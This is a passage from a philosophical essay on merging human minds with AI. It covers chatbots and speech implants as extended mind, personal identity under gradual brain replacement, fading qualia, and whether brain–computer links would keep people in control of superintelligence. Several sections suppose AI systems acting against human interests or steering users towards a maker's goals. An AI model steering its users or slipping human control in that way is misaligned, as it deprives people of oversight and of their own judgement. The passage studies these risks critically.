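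To support their claim that brains and machines work on different principles, Adams and Aizawa noted that brains can process language and recognise faces in varied conditions, while personal computers and mobile phones could not. An ordinary phone now does both. The principles may still differ, since a phone could reach the same results in another way. Their test of non-derived content clearly excludes a notebook, but it gives a much less clear result for an AI model. Training set the model's weights, so no convention fixed what they stand for. One could say that the model's meanings derive from the human writing it was trained on. But Adams and Aizawa deny that a similar dependence makes content derived in people. Nobody could picture those overlapping circles before someone invented them, and they treat this as only a fact about the picture's history.

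### A notebook, a chatbot and a speech implant

Clark and Chalmers wrote their conditions with a notebook in mind. They are harder to apply to a chatbot run by a company or a speech implant whose decoder suggests words.

Otto meets the constancy condition because he carries the notebook everywhere. A heavy user may consult a chatbot just as often, but her access depends on a company that can suspend her account or retire the model. A short outage would not matter, since sleep and drink interrupt Inga's memory too, but permanent loss of access would. In *The ethics of extension*, Stronge (2026) asks what it means to pay rent for part of one's own mind. Someone who cannot otherwise speak intelligibly uses the decoder for nearly everything she says aloud, as long as it stays calibrated.

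Otto's notebook, the chatbot and the decoder all offer fairly direct access. Otto has to find the page, and the chatbot's user has to put her question into words, but Clark and Chalmers do not require access to be fast. They describe a woman called Lucy whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and they say she still believes what is stored there. The decoder offers the most direct access, because the user's attempt to speak serves as the request.

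Automatic endorsement depends more on the user. Otto trusts his notebook completely. Clark held that mobile access to Google failed this criterion. In 1998, he and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several criteria, except for someone who was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. That now describes many people. Some users check what a chatbot tells them and others don't, so the same model could be part of one person's mind but only a source of advice for another.

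With the implant, whether the user endorses a sentence depends on the design. Suppose she tries to say "bold" but the language model ranks "cold" as more likely. If the computer displays the sentence and waits, she can reject it. If it speaks at once, other people hear "cold" before she has judged it. She may then let the word stand because correcting it is tiring, which is much weaker than endorsing it.

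Only the notebook clearly meets the condition of past endorsement, because Otto accepted each entry before he wrote it down. A chatbot's answer is usually new to the person who asked, although notes she saved in it herself might meet the condition. The implant's user agreed to have the device, but she never considered the probability it assigns to "cold".

It would be a mistake to drop the requirement of past endorsement lightly. Clark and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum was on 51st Street. They conclude that he believes it is there. If a chatbot's contents counted among its users' beliefs in the same way, a company could change what millions of people believe by updating the model while they slept. That is very hard to accept, and the requirement rules it out. Clark and Chalmers ask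 whether Otto would believe information that somebody else had planted in his notebook, but they leave the question open.

The decoder does better under the parity principle because it performs a process rather than storing beliefs. Brains also choose words, mostly without our noticing, and we call that part of thinking. Software that picks "cold" from several candidates does a small part of the same job. The electrodes' position inside the brain makes no difference, and the decoder may well run on a computer outside it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, suggest calling such mixtures "midtended" cognition, a category between what a person directs from within and what outside processes contribute. A sentence that the user began and the model finished fits this category.

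Some philosophers prefer a different test. Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023), by the philosopher Palermos, proposes that an artefact joins a person's mind only if the two keep acting on each other while the person does a mental task. This sensibly excludes desks and lamps. But it easily admits chatbots, since each reply prompts the next question, and by the same standard a colleague in a long argument would also count as part of one's mind. Palermos calls Neuralink's chips perhaps the most impressive mind-extending technology to date, which is too much praise for an implant that moves a cursor.

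### Automatic endorsement and opaque software

Clark's conditions require a user to endorse the software's answers automatically, which conflicts with the caution that opaque software calls for. A user who checks every answer is treating the software like another person's advice, so by these conditions it is not part of her mind. If she stops checking, it may become part of her mind, but she will no longer notice when it goes wrong.

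The researchers Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's output without critical evaluation. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues object that the term makes no sense if the system is part of the user's mind, because people cannot surrender to themselves. But calling the system part of the user's mind does not change her behavior or make the system's answers more reliable.

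A defender of merging could point out that people trust their own memories without checking them, and that nobody can inspect their own brain. This is a fair reply, and it shows that trust without inspection is not always foolish. Clark also asks only that a person accept the information "more-or-less" automatically and not usually scrutinise it, which leaves room for testing a system first and making spot checks later. Wharton Executive Education (2026) argues that deferring to AI may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people. Someone who has followed a navigation app for years, and has nearly always arrived, has good grounds for following it again.

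Such a track record is most useful where mistakes show up quickly. People soon notice a wrong turn, but they may never find out that a summary left out the one study that mattered. The record also applies only to the version of the software that produced it, and a company can replace that version overnight with one trained towards a different goal. Inga's memory will fade and distort, but no company will replace it like that.

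Otto can safely trust his notebook because he checked the information when he wrote it down. The condition that protects him is therefore past endorsement, which Clark and Chalmers were most willing to give up. A chatbot's user has no comparable point at which she checks what the system contains. To get something similar, she or someone she trusts would have to examine the system before she relied on it, and again whenever it changed.

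### Clark on generative AI, and System 0

Clark returned to the subject in *Nature Communications* in May 2025. According to a podcast episode that shares the article's title, *Extending minds with generative AI*, he treats AI's growing part in human thinking as a stage in a much longer cognitive history. That is reassuring, because people have relied on writing and other aids for thousands of years without obvious harm to their minds. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, accept much of this history and agree that such aids often led people to specialise, with no general decline. But they think generative AI differs from earlier aids, which supported narrower tasks, because it produces explanations, weighs evidence and recommends actions. The difference seems real, since Otto's notebook contained only what he had written in it.

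Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2024) adds a System 0, made up of all the AI systems that a person deals with. It argues that these systems select and arrange information before either intuition or deliberation begins. For example, a person who reads an "AI Overview" in Google Search has let AI decide which websites matter before she starts to think.

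This makes the problem of caution worse. A person can endorse an answer, even automatically, only if she receives it. She never receives the results that the system ranked too low to show, so she can't endorse or doubt them. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues add that better systems blend into daily routines more smoothly and become harder to notice.

It is less clear that System 0 is part of anyone's mind. Chiriatti and colleagues described it in 2024 as shaping the inputs to the other two systems "rather than simply extending them", but their 2025 paper, *System 0*, calls it a cognitive extension. A newspaper editor also decides what readers see before they start thinking, and nobody considers the editor part of the readers' minds. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues reply that a newspaper influences its readers in one direction only, while AI adapts to each user and the user responds.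 That may well make the influence stronger, but it does not make it part of the person, and here Adams and Aizawa's objection seems right.

The evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Gutoreva and colleagues, who favour the idea, describe System 0 as a proposal that has not yet been directly validated by experiment or observation. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues suggest taking AI away from people and measuring how they cope. This would show how much people depend on AI, but not whether it is part of their minds, since a climber can also depend on a guide without the guide being part of the climber. In *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger doubts that the change is so deep and asks whether people who don't use ChatGPT are really that different from those who do.

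The most useful part of the proposal holds despite these doubts, because a system that filters what people see can serve its maker's goals whether or not it counts as part of their minds. Otto's notebook serves his own purposes, but a company trains its AI system towards goals that the user did not choose and often cannot discover. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues call it "cognitive colonization" when such a system becomes part of how a person thinks and pushes her towards conclusions she would reject on reflection. They admit that our own intuitions do this too, for example through unconscious prejudice, but say that those at least developed along with us.

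Giuseppe Riva, one of the originators of System 0, wants interfaces that show users how certain the AI is. Università Cattolica's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Cognition* reports that he also sees an obstacle, because people tend to avoid mental effort and often accept a machine's directions even when it offers explanations. Showing uncertainty could still make someone pause over an answer she asked for, but it would not reveal the sources the system left out.

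## Whether the merged person would be the same person

If machines replaced a woman's brain, the person who woke up after the operation could have her memories and habits without being her. Someone might then say that she had died and left a successor. Nobody would say that about a woman who relies on a chatbot, however heavily.

People use "the same person" in two ways. A family may say that a man is not the same person since his accident, meaning that his character has changed. He is still numerically identical to the man they knew, which means he is one and the same individual. Two people can also be exactly similar without being numerically identical. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule, but Chalmers would still die if someone killed him and spared the twin.

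Philosophers distinguish both of these from what matters in survival, which is the relation that gives someone a selfish reason to care about a future person. Most of us assume that we have such a reason only if we will be that person. If we are wrong, a procedure could fail to preserve a woman and still give her everything she wanted from staying alive.

### Four theories and five cases

Suppose artificial parts can do exactly what neurons do, setting aside for now whether they would support experience. Surgeons could add a memory chip to a patient's brain, replace half of the brain, replace all of it at 1% a day, or replace all of it at once. They could also scan the brain and build a copy while the patient lives on.

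According to the psychological continuity theory, a future person is you if her memories, beliefs and character come from yours in roughly the way that yours today come from yesterday's. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), thought that ordinary survival also involves keeping enough of the same brain, and that in some cases there is no answer to whether a person has survived. This did not alarm him, because he thought the psychological connection is what matters, and a replica would have it too. Animalists, such as Eric Olson, believe we are biological organisms. A few philosophers believe we are brains, or parts of brains.

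| Case | Psychological continuity | Parfit | We are animals | We are brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added memory chip | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Half the brain replaced | Survives | Perhaps no definite answer, but what matters is preserved | Survives if the body stays alive | Unclear |
| All replaced over a hundred days | Survives | Perhaps no definite answer, but what matters is preserved | Survives if the body stays alive | Probably dies, at no exact step |
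| All replaced at once | Survives, if the new brain's states come from the old one in the right way | A replica, but about as good as surviving | Disputed | Dies |
| Copy made while the original lives | Both people qualify, so the theory needs another rule | What matters holds for both | The original survives; the copy is someone else | The original survives; the copy is someone else |

Philosophers developed these theories largely with other cases in mind, so some of the verdicts on merging are inferences. An animal with an artificial heart is still the same animal, and for animalists an artificial brain that kept the body breathing might be no different, though this may seem surprisingly permissive. Animalists should worry more about leaving the body. Olson remarks in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that you couldn't point to a computer and say that it was once a microscopic embryo.

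The copy causes the most trouble for psychological continuity. If the copy and the woman who leaves the scanner are both continuous with the patient, both should be her, but one person cannot be two. The usual fix is to add that a person survives only if there is no branching. Olson points out that a harmless scan would then kill the patient, because two people would be continuous with her and neither could be her. Secretly copying your brain could end your life without anyone noticing. Another fix counts only the closest successor, so the woman with the old body is the patient. But then whether the copy is the patient depends on whether someone else is alive, which is an odd thing for survival to depend on.

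Olson also imagines that a scan of Wittgenstein's brain has turned up. The British Wittgenstein Society wants to question a replica, because it thinks Wittgenstein himself has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself, to attract visitors. Both would load the same information into a computer, and the Austrians could do nothing differently to get the original. If transferring information were enough to move a person, there would be no difference between Wittgenstein and a replica of him.

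Parfit could accept that, since he thought a replica would have what matters. To test this, Olson describes kidnappers who will scan his brain, create a computer person just like him, and torture whichever of the two he chooses. If the copy had everything that matters to him, he should be indifferent, but he would far rather they tortured the copy. Most people would probably choose the same way. Olson admits that this reaction may be mistaken, and it could reflect a concern for our own bodies that we acquired long before anyone thought of copying minds.

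### Schneider's argument that merging could end a person

The philosopher Susan Schneider warns that people who merge with AI may end their lives without knowing it. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, contains an argument that one can set out like this:

1. Every person has essential properties, which she must keep for as long as she exists.
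2. An enhancement that removes an essential property ends the person, however well it works for whoever remains.
3. Transhumanists such as Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom say that what is essential is the person's pattern, meaning the computation that her brain carries out.
4. A copy can have the same pattern without being the same person, so the pattern is not enough.
5. The natural repair is to require a continuous path through space and time as well, but this rules out uploading.
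6. Radical enhancement changes the pattern itself, so even without uploading it may end the person.

For step 4, Schneider uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Its hero, Jake Sullivan, has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to move his mind into an android. He agrees that the android will take over his possessions and legal identity. When the scan ends, Jake is still lying in the tube with his tumour, while the android goes on to live the life he wanted for himself. Schneider concludes that the android is a different person, even if it has his memories.

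That is a strong argument against the view that having the same pattern is enough to be the same person, unless one agrees with Parfit that being Jake isn't what counts. Step 5 rules out a jump from a scanner to an android, but it is less useful against merging, because chips that replace neurons inside someone's skull stay on the path the neurons were following. The argument against a gradual merger therefore depends on step 6.

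In *Mind design*, another extract from the book, Schneider imagines a shop in 2045 that sells a "Human Calculator" chip for mathematical talent and a "Hive Mind" chip for experiencing the innermost thoughts of loved ones. Someone who bought every chip on sale would think very differently afterwards. But a child also comes to think very differently as she grows up, and she survives the change. Chalmers holds that if a mind is overhauled one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage, it is reasonable to think that the person survives.

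To answer him, a defender of step 6 would have to say how much change is too much, or how fast is too fast. Requiring a continuous path does not help. *Artificial You*, a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that this requirement provides no principled line between uploading and the small, gradual enhancements that a person would presumably survive. So the argument does not identify a step at which identity would be lost, but it still establishes a risk, which is all that the word "may" requires.

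Schneider has sometimes made stronger claims. Nautilus' *Would You Have Any Cosmetic Neurology Done?* quotes her as saying that an uploaded person would not be conscious and that uploading is "suicide". The six steps don't support the claim about consciousness, and the extract from her book leaves open whether a microchip could do the job of conscious brain tissue.

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* describes a further difficulty. Transhumanists defend uploading by saying that personal identity is just a matter of patterns. If they are right, they need to explain why anyone should want to survive as a posthuman, and if they return to the ordinary view of identity, they need to explain how such survival is possible.

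### Chalmers's case for gradual replacement

Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) gives the best-known argument that a person could survive the replacement of the whole brain. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain at a time with silicon circuits that do the same work. Chalmers spaces the operations a month apart, but the argument is the same if they are a day apart. Dave₀ is Dave before the first operation, and Daveₙ is the person after n operations.

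1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave₀.
3. Therefore Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

Premise 2 is hard to fault, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject premise 1, and Chalmers asks at which operation it fails. If the objector says the 51st, he divides that operation into smaller ones until the objector has to say that replacing a single neuron killed Dave. Neurons die in everyone's brain, so the objector would also have to wonder whether ordinary cell death could kill us without our noticing.

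An objector doesn't have to name the step at which Dave dies. Removing grains from a heap of sand eventually leaves no heap, though nobody can say which grain makes the difference. Survival might also come in degrees, so that Dave dies slowly over the hundred days. Chalmers answers that the matter in our brains is also replaced over the years, and asks why that isn't slowly killing us too.

Dave's surgery is less like the brain's natural renewal than it looks, because a living brain renews itself with more living tissue, whereas the surgeons replace that tissue with something else. Olson believes that a material thing has to cause its own continued existence. Outside help such as food and medical care can contribute, but it can't be the only cause. Someone who thinks we are brains can say that metabolism keeps a brain in existence, whereas the surgeons gradually remove it, without saying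 exactly when it ceases to exist.

Chalmers has another argument that does not depend on counting steps. If Dave stays awake throughout, and no single replacement interrupts his consciousness, then one stream of consciousness runs from beginning to end. Chalmers thinks this is an extremely strong reason to say that Dave remains the same person. This argument seems more persuasive than the numbered one, but it assumes that silicon can support consciousness.

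Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave can survive it over years, he can presumably survive it over hours, then minutes, then seconds, and it is hard to see why he could not survive it in an instant. But the copy case leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose a scan leaves the original, BioDave, unharmed and creates DigiDave in a computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is not, and it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could make DigiDave into Dave.

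Chalmers accepts that the two arguments can't both be sound. He thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the stages in between are needed to preserve identity from one system to the next. If shipwrights replace a ship's planks one after another, it seems to remain the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch seems to be a new one. Olson doubts that anyone believes in gradual uploading but not instant uploading. Yet he holds that a material thing can change all its matter over time but not all at once, which seems like a good reason to treat the two kinds of uploading differently.

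Adding a copy to gradual replacement is harder but possible. The surgeons could keep alive every piece of tissue they removed and, on the last day, reassemble the old brain in another body. One person would then have a silicon brain and have been awake throughout, while the other would have all of Dave's original tissue. Chalmers's argument favours the person with the silicon brain, and the view that we are brains favours the other. Few people could be confident about which of them is Dave.

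### Would the experience last?

A machine that behaved exactly like Dave might still feel nothing. If so, the operation would have ended Dave's conscious experience, even if his friends never noticed. Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that this would not happen. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache hurts.

Chalmers begins by supposing that he is wrong, and that Robot, a silicon duplicate of a conscious person, has no conscious experience. If the person's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that do exactly the same work, the final result is Robot. Somewhere along the way, experience must either stop suddenly or fade. If it stopped suddenly, replacing a single neuron would end a rich inner life, and Chalmers knows of no law of nature with such an abrupt break.

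If experience faded, there would be someone halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms, because his parts work just as the original neurons did. But he experiences only pale pink and murky brown. He is rational, attentive and functioning normally, yet wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes that experience does not fade and that Robot must be conscious.

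The philosopher John Searle imagined a worse outcome, in which the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that this new thought has nowhere in the brain to occur, because the remaining neurons do just what they did before and Searle would hardly say that the chips are having it. This reply seems right if a change in someone's beliefs requires some change in how the brain works.

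Mogensen (2025) replies with an analogy in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. If a sculptor gradually replaces the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, at some stage there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of somebody else. Mogensen suggests that experience may be a pattern of activity in brain tissue, much as a bronze is a shape in a certain metal. On this view, as chips replace neurons, it becomes indeterminate whether Joe is having the original experience, but he never has a different, duller one. So he is never both definitely conscious and badly wrong about what he feels.

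Mogensen answers people who insist that there must be an exact cut-off with an analogy. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter until no sentence is left, but the socks it describes never get paler. Experience might stay vivid in the same way until the brain activity that carries it gives out.

Mogensen's reply requires rejecting the view, held by many philosophers including Chalmers, that a being either has some experience or has none, with nothing in between. He also has to address the case where surgeons replace all the neurons for vision first, which might leave a blind patient who insists that he can see. He answers that no part of the brain produces experience by itself, so the operation puts the patient's whole experience in doubt instead of removing only his sight. Mogensen accepts that both assumptions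 are controversial, but he only has to show that silicon might lack experience despite Chalmers's argument, and he seems to succeed.

Joe's mistake may not be so absurd. Some people with brain damage are blind and deny it. Chalmers says that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. Mogensen reports Ned Block's objection that this assumes a system is healthy whenever its parts play the right roles, which is close to the point in dispute. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, also sees nothing absurd in the idea that a real change in experience could escape introspection.

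Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers only chips that do exactly what the old neurons did. People who want to merge with AI hope instead for a system that reasons better than their own tissue or has thoughts they could not have had. Such an implant would change how the brain works, so the argument can't show that experience would continue unchanged.

### Deciding without knowing which theory is true

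Experts disagree too much to settle the matter for a patient. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34% favoured a psychological theory of identity and 17% a biological one. The survey included a question about teleportation but none about uploading. If a teleporter destroyed a person and rebuilt her from new matter, 38% said she would survive and 31% said she would die.

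A cautious patient can start with what the four theories agree on. They all allow an added memory chip that leaves her brain tissue working. If she has to replace tissue, replacing it slowly is at least as safe as replacing it all at once. Chalmers calls gradual uploading the safest kind and would happily choose it over staying in an increasingly slow biological body, but he would hesitate before an instant, destructive upload. She should also avoid Jake's mistake of signing her possessions over to a copy because she assumes she will be the one enjoying them.

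The decision also depends on what she has to lose. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that silicon supports experience and, if it does, a 60% chance that she would survive the operation. Her overall chance of surviving is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. If she is about to die, that is a very good offer. If she is healthy and expects forty more good years, the new life would have to last about 95 equally good years for the gamble to break even on average, and she would still have a 58% chance of losing everything. A promise of endless life would make almost any odds look worth taking, which is a reason to be wary of such promises. If Parfit is right, she should replace the 60% with her estimate of the chance that what matters in survival is preserved, which may be much higher.

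Schneider advises people to understand what is essential to them before they redesign themselves. In the newspaper article *Should You Merge With A.I.?* she calls knowingly giving up an essential property "tantamount to suicide". Taken literally, her advice would postpone radical mergers indefinitely, since philosophers have argued about the self for centuries without agreeing. Successful operations would not settle the question either, because Dave₁₀₀ would say he was still Dave whether or not it was true. Chalmers expects most people to be convinced once their friends and relatives have had the operation and seem normal. He is probably right, but their confidence would not be evidence that the merged person is the same person.

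The advice is more useful as a reason to delay irreversible procedures. A healthy person loses little by choosing a removable implant, although that does not address the separate worry that her own share of the thinking might become negligible. Someone whose brain tissue is already dying has much less to gain from waiting, and gradual replacement could still be her best option even though it might not preserve her.

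## The argument that merging would protect people from superintelligent AI

Some people would accept the risks of merging, including the risk of not surviving as the same person, because they think it is more dangerous to stay separate from AI. Their argument has five premises:

1. People will build superintelligence.
2. If it is separate from people, it may act against their interests.
3. A person who merged with it would share its power.
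4. Engineers can make the link fast enough, and soon enough.
5. The human part of the merged being would go on setting the goals.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about one in three.

### Musk's version and Altman's

Musk's version of the argument is about speed. ITPro's *Elon Musk* reports that he told an audience in Dubai that AI can process a trillion bits a second and people only ten. (One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options.) At those rates, a machine processes a hundred billion bits while its human supervisor processes one. She can't describe what she wants in much detail, and by the time she objects to something, the machine has long since gone on to other things. A faster link would let her say more and object sooner. Musk therefore suggested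 that it "maybe solves the control problem", the problem of keeping people in control of a system more capable than they are.

Musk thinks people need the link even if AI turns out to be friendly. At a Neuralink presentation that Verdict covered, he said that "even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind", but that with a fast enough interface "we can actually go along for the ride". Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) describes medical implants as a stepping stone in his plan.

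Musk has also explained in interviews why the human part might stay in charge. The older regions of the brain, which produce hunger, fear and desire, are much less intelligent than the cortex, yet much of what the cortex does serves to satisfy them. AI could become a third layer that serves the other two in the same way.

Altman's version aims to prevent the conflict between species that his essay predicted. He considers superhuman AI certain unless people destroy themselves first, and he warns that worldwide coordination is slow. If nobody can stop it, people can either compete with it or join it. Two firms in a price war have no reason to continue once they merge, and Altman hopes people and AI would likewise stop being rivals. The purpose of merging in this version is to give both sides the same interests, so it doesn't depend on any particular data rate.

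### Would a merged person share the power?

The first two premises are the easiest to accept. Experts disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, and some doubt that it ever will, but an unlikely danger can still be worth preparing for, which is why people buy fire insurance. The second premise is only that a separate system may act against us.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell objects to the whole plan in *Human Compatible* (2019). If people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, he remarks, perhaps they have made a mistake. He would rather change how people design AI. Altman could answer that it may be too late to correct the mistake, and that surgery would then be better than nothing. Russell's remark is a good reason to try other approaches first, but it does not show that merging would fail.

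The third premise is weaker, because a connection to something powerful does not by itself give a person any of its power. An airline passenger travels as fast as the pilot but doesn't choose the destination, and Musk himself described the merged person as "along for the ride". Joining one AI system would also not protect anyone from the others. A system with no human part would have an advantage over a merged one because it could act without waiting for a person to decide.

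A defender of merging can reply that the merged person would have her own superintelligence to protect her. But if it reliably acts on her behalf, it can protect her just as well from a data centre as from inside her head. Merging gives her extra protection only if the closer link lets her direct the system better than she could by typing or talking.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that a closer link would make little difference, because the slow part is a person's thinking and not her fingers. They arrive at the same figure for humans as Musk. A skilled typist manages 120 words a minute, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. At five characters a word, that gives

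2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

They leave out how hard the typist hits each key, since this does not change the text.

If fingers were the bottleneck, people should process information much faster when they hardly have to move. Zheng and Meister check this with blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, in which a player studies the cube and then solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so memorising one means taking in 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which works out at 11.8 bits a second. Another champion memorised a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits a second. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and Zheng and Meister say they can't explain why so little of this information reaches behaviour. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at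 about 10 bits a second, and say that he could use a telephone instead.

The best implants now work at roughly this speed. Neuralink announced a cursor record of 11.32 bits a second in October 2026. The company claims this beats most able-bodied people, but nobody has checked the comparison independently, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026). Neuralink puts ordinary mouse use at 8 to 10 bits a second, according to Tesla Mag. But *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found only 4.8 to 6.4 for the mouse, and less than 0.5 for a BCI that needs no surgery. In a trial that Mass General Brigham describes, a participant with an implant typed 110 characters a minute, with errors in 1.6% of words.

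| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Writing by hand through an implant | 1.5 |
| Typing through an implant, at 110 characters a minute | About 2 |
| Speaking through an implant, at 62 words a minute | About 5 |
| Typing English on a keyboard | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Moving a cursor through an implant (Neuralink's record) | 11.32 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
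| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

(The rates for typing and speaking through an implant apply Zheng and Meister's one bit per character to the measured speeds. Cursor rates use a different formula, so they are only roughly comparable.)

Reported rates can also make a device look better than it is. Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, imagine a user who might want to say any of 1,000 equally likely words. A decoder with a vocabulary of 50 of those words that never makes a mistake scores 100% for accuracy, but it covers only 5% of what she wants to say and conveys an average of 0.28 bits per intended word. A decoder that covers all 1,000 words and is right half the time conveys 3.98 bits. Among real systems, *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer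 Interfaces* (2026) lists an implant that produced 90.9 words a minute when the user chose from 50 set phrases, but 47.5 with a vocabulary of 1,024 words.

Critics have disputed the figure of ten bits a second on several grounds. It is certainly not exact, as the rates for reading show. Estimates for speech depend on what one counts, and *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) gives about 39 bits a second for the sounds but about 13 for the words. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* puts the capacity of conscious control lower, at 3 or 4 bits a second. These objections do little to help Musk's argument, since a person who managed 50 bits a second would still be twenty billion times slower than his figure of a trillion.

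Sauerbrei and Pruszynski make a more serious criticism in a published comment, which *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) summarises. They accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, but not for the unconscious control of movement, which in their view occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. In *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*, the implant maker Paradromics estimates the rate for movement at 465 bits a second, based on 14 groups of joints that can each take ten positions and are sampled ten times a second. This calculation assumes that every joint could be in any position at every moment. A walking person's knees and hips move in predictable ways, so the estimate overstates how much information their movement carries.

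Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are probably right about movement, and a prosthetic arm may well need a fast link. But the argument for merging is about supervising a superintelligence, which requires deliberate thought. Even Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, accepts in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that perception and behaviour consistently stay below 50 bits a second. His company claims in *Think Fast* that its device transmits more than 200 bits a second on a benchmark the company designed, but the device's rate does not show that anyone can make choices that quickly.

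Musk could still say that these experiments measure only a person's output, and that people might form plans much faster than they can express them. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, agrees that nobody has ruled this out. More electrodes would make decoding more accurate. But a word can become active in the brain without the person meaning to say it, so the person still has to select and confirm what they want to express. Jiang expects this step to limit the gains from ever larger implants.

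The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised similar doubts in *Superintelligence* (2014). Implant surgery risks infection and bleeding, and healthy people can get most of the benefits from a computer outside the body. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and the visual cortex is very good at making sense of them. Sending more would not make anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain improved too. Downloading thoughts directly would be harder still, because each brain represents ideas in its own way. Musk is more concerned with output than input, but Zheng and Meister's example of cube players suggests that the same limit applies to both.

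### Implants have moved more slowly than AI

The fourth premise also requires the link to arrive in time. In March 2025 the research organisation METR reported that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024. Neuralink took almost three years to go from its first participant to more than 30. Its pivotal trial will follow people with ALS for 24 months after surgery, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). If task length keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about elevenfold during each participant's follow-up. A device that healthy people could use for thinking would need its own trials.

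Musk announced at the end of 2025 that Neuralink would begin "high-volume production". Carolina Aguilar, who runs a competitor, told The Debrief that she took this to mean hundreds of implants a year, moving towards the low thousands, and eventually perhaps tens of thousands. At 50,000 a year, half a million people would have an implant after a decade, or about one in 16,000 people alive today. That might give a small group an advantage, but it would not protect humanity.

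AI could speed up work on implants. Neuralink says a model trained on 50,000 hours of brain recordings has cut calibration for some users from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. But it can't shorten a two-year follow-up, because the purpose of the follow-up is to see what happens to people over two years.

Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* describes a recent demonstration in which a man in Neuralink's speech trial thinks the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. An agent built on Grok, an AI model from Musk's company xAI, then does the task on his computer by itself. Neuralink presents this as a first glimpse of what a faster connection would allow, but the man gives only a short command, and the agent could do the same for someone who spoke it aloud.

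### One part in 1,025

Suppose the merger works, and the human and artificial parts begin with equal capacity. The human part stays the same while the artificial part doubles n times. The human share of the whole is then

share = 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ)

Suppose the human and artificial parts start with equal capacity and only the artificial part grows. After ten doublings, it has 1,024 times the capacity of the human part, and the human share of the total is about 0.1%. After twenty, the human share is less than one in a million. At seven months per doubling, the first ten would take just under six years. "Capacity" is a vague word, but the arithmetic is the same for anything that doubles in only one of the two parts.

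Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, turns a related worry into a formal model. He assumes that consent is genuine only if the person's own brain does the processing that makes it valid. A machine can help, but the brain has to handle whatever passes between them, so this flow cannot exceed the brain's capacity, Φ. If g is a function that increases with both the brain's capacity and the flow, then

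capacity for genuine consent ≤ g(Φ, Φ)

The machine does not appear on the right-hand side, so improving it does not raise the limit. Kitamura also assumes that AI grows exponentially, and concludes that people with implants alone would eventually fall behind. This conclusion follows from his assumptions, not from an experiment. His assumption about consent is reasonable, however, and the fifth premise depends on something like it, because a person who leaves every decision to a machine is not setting the goals.

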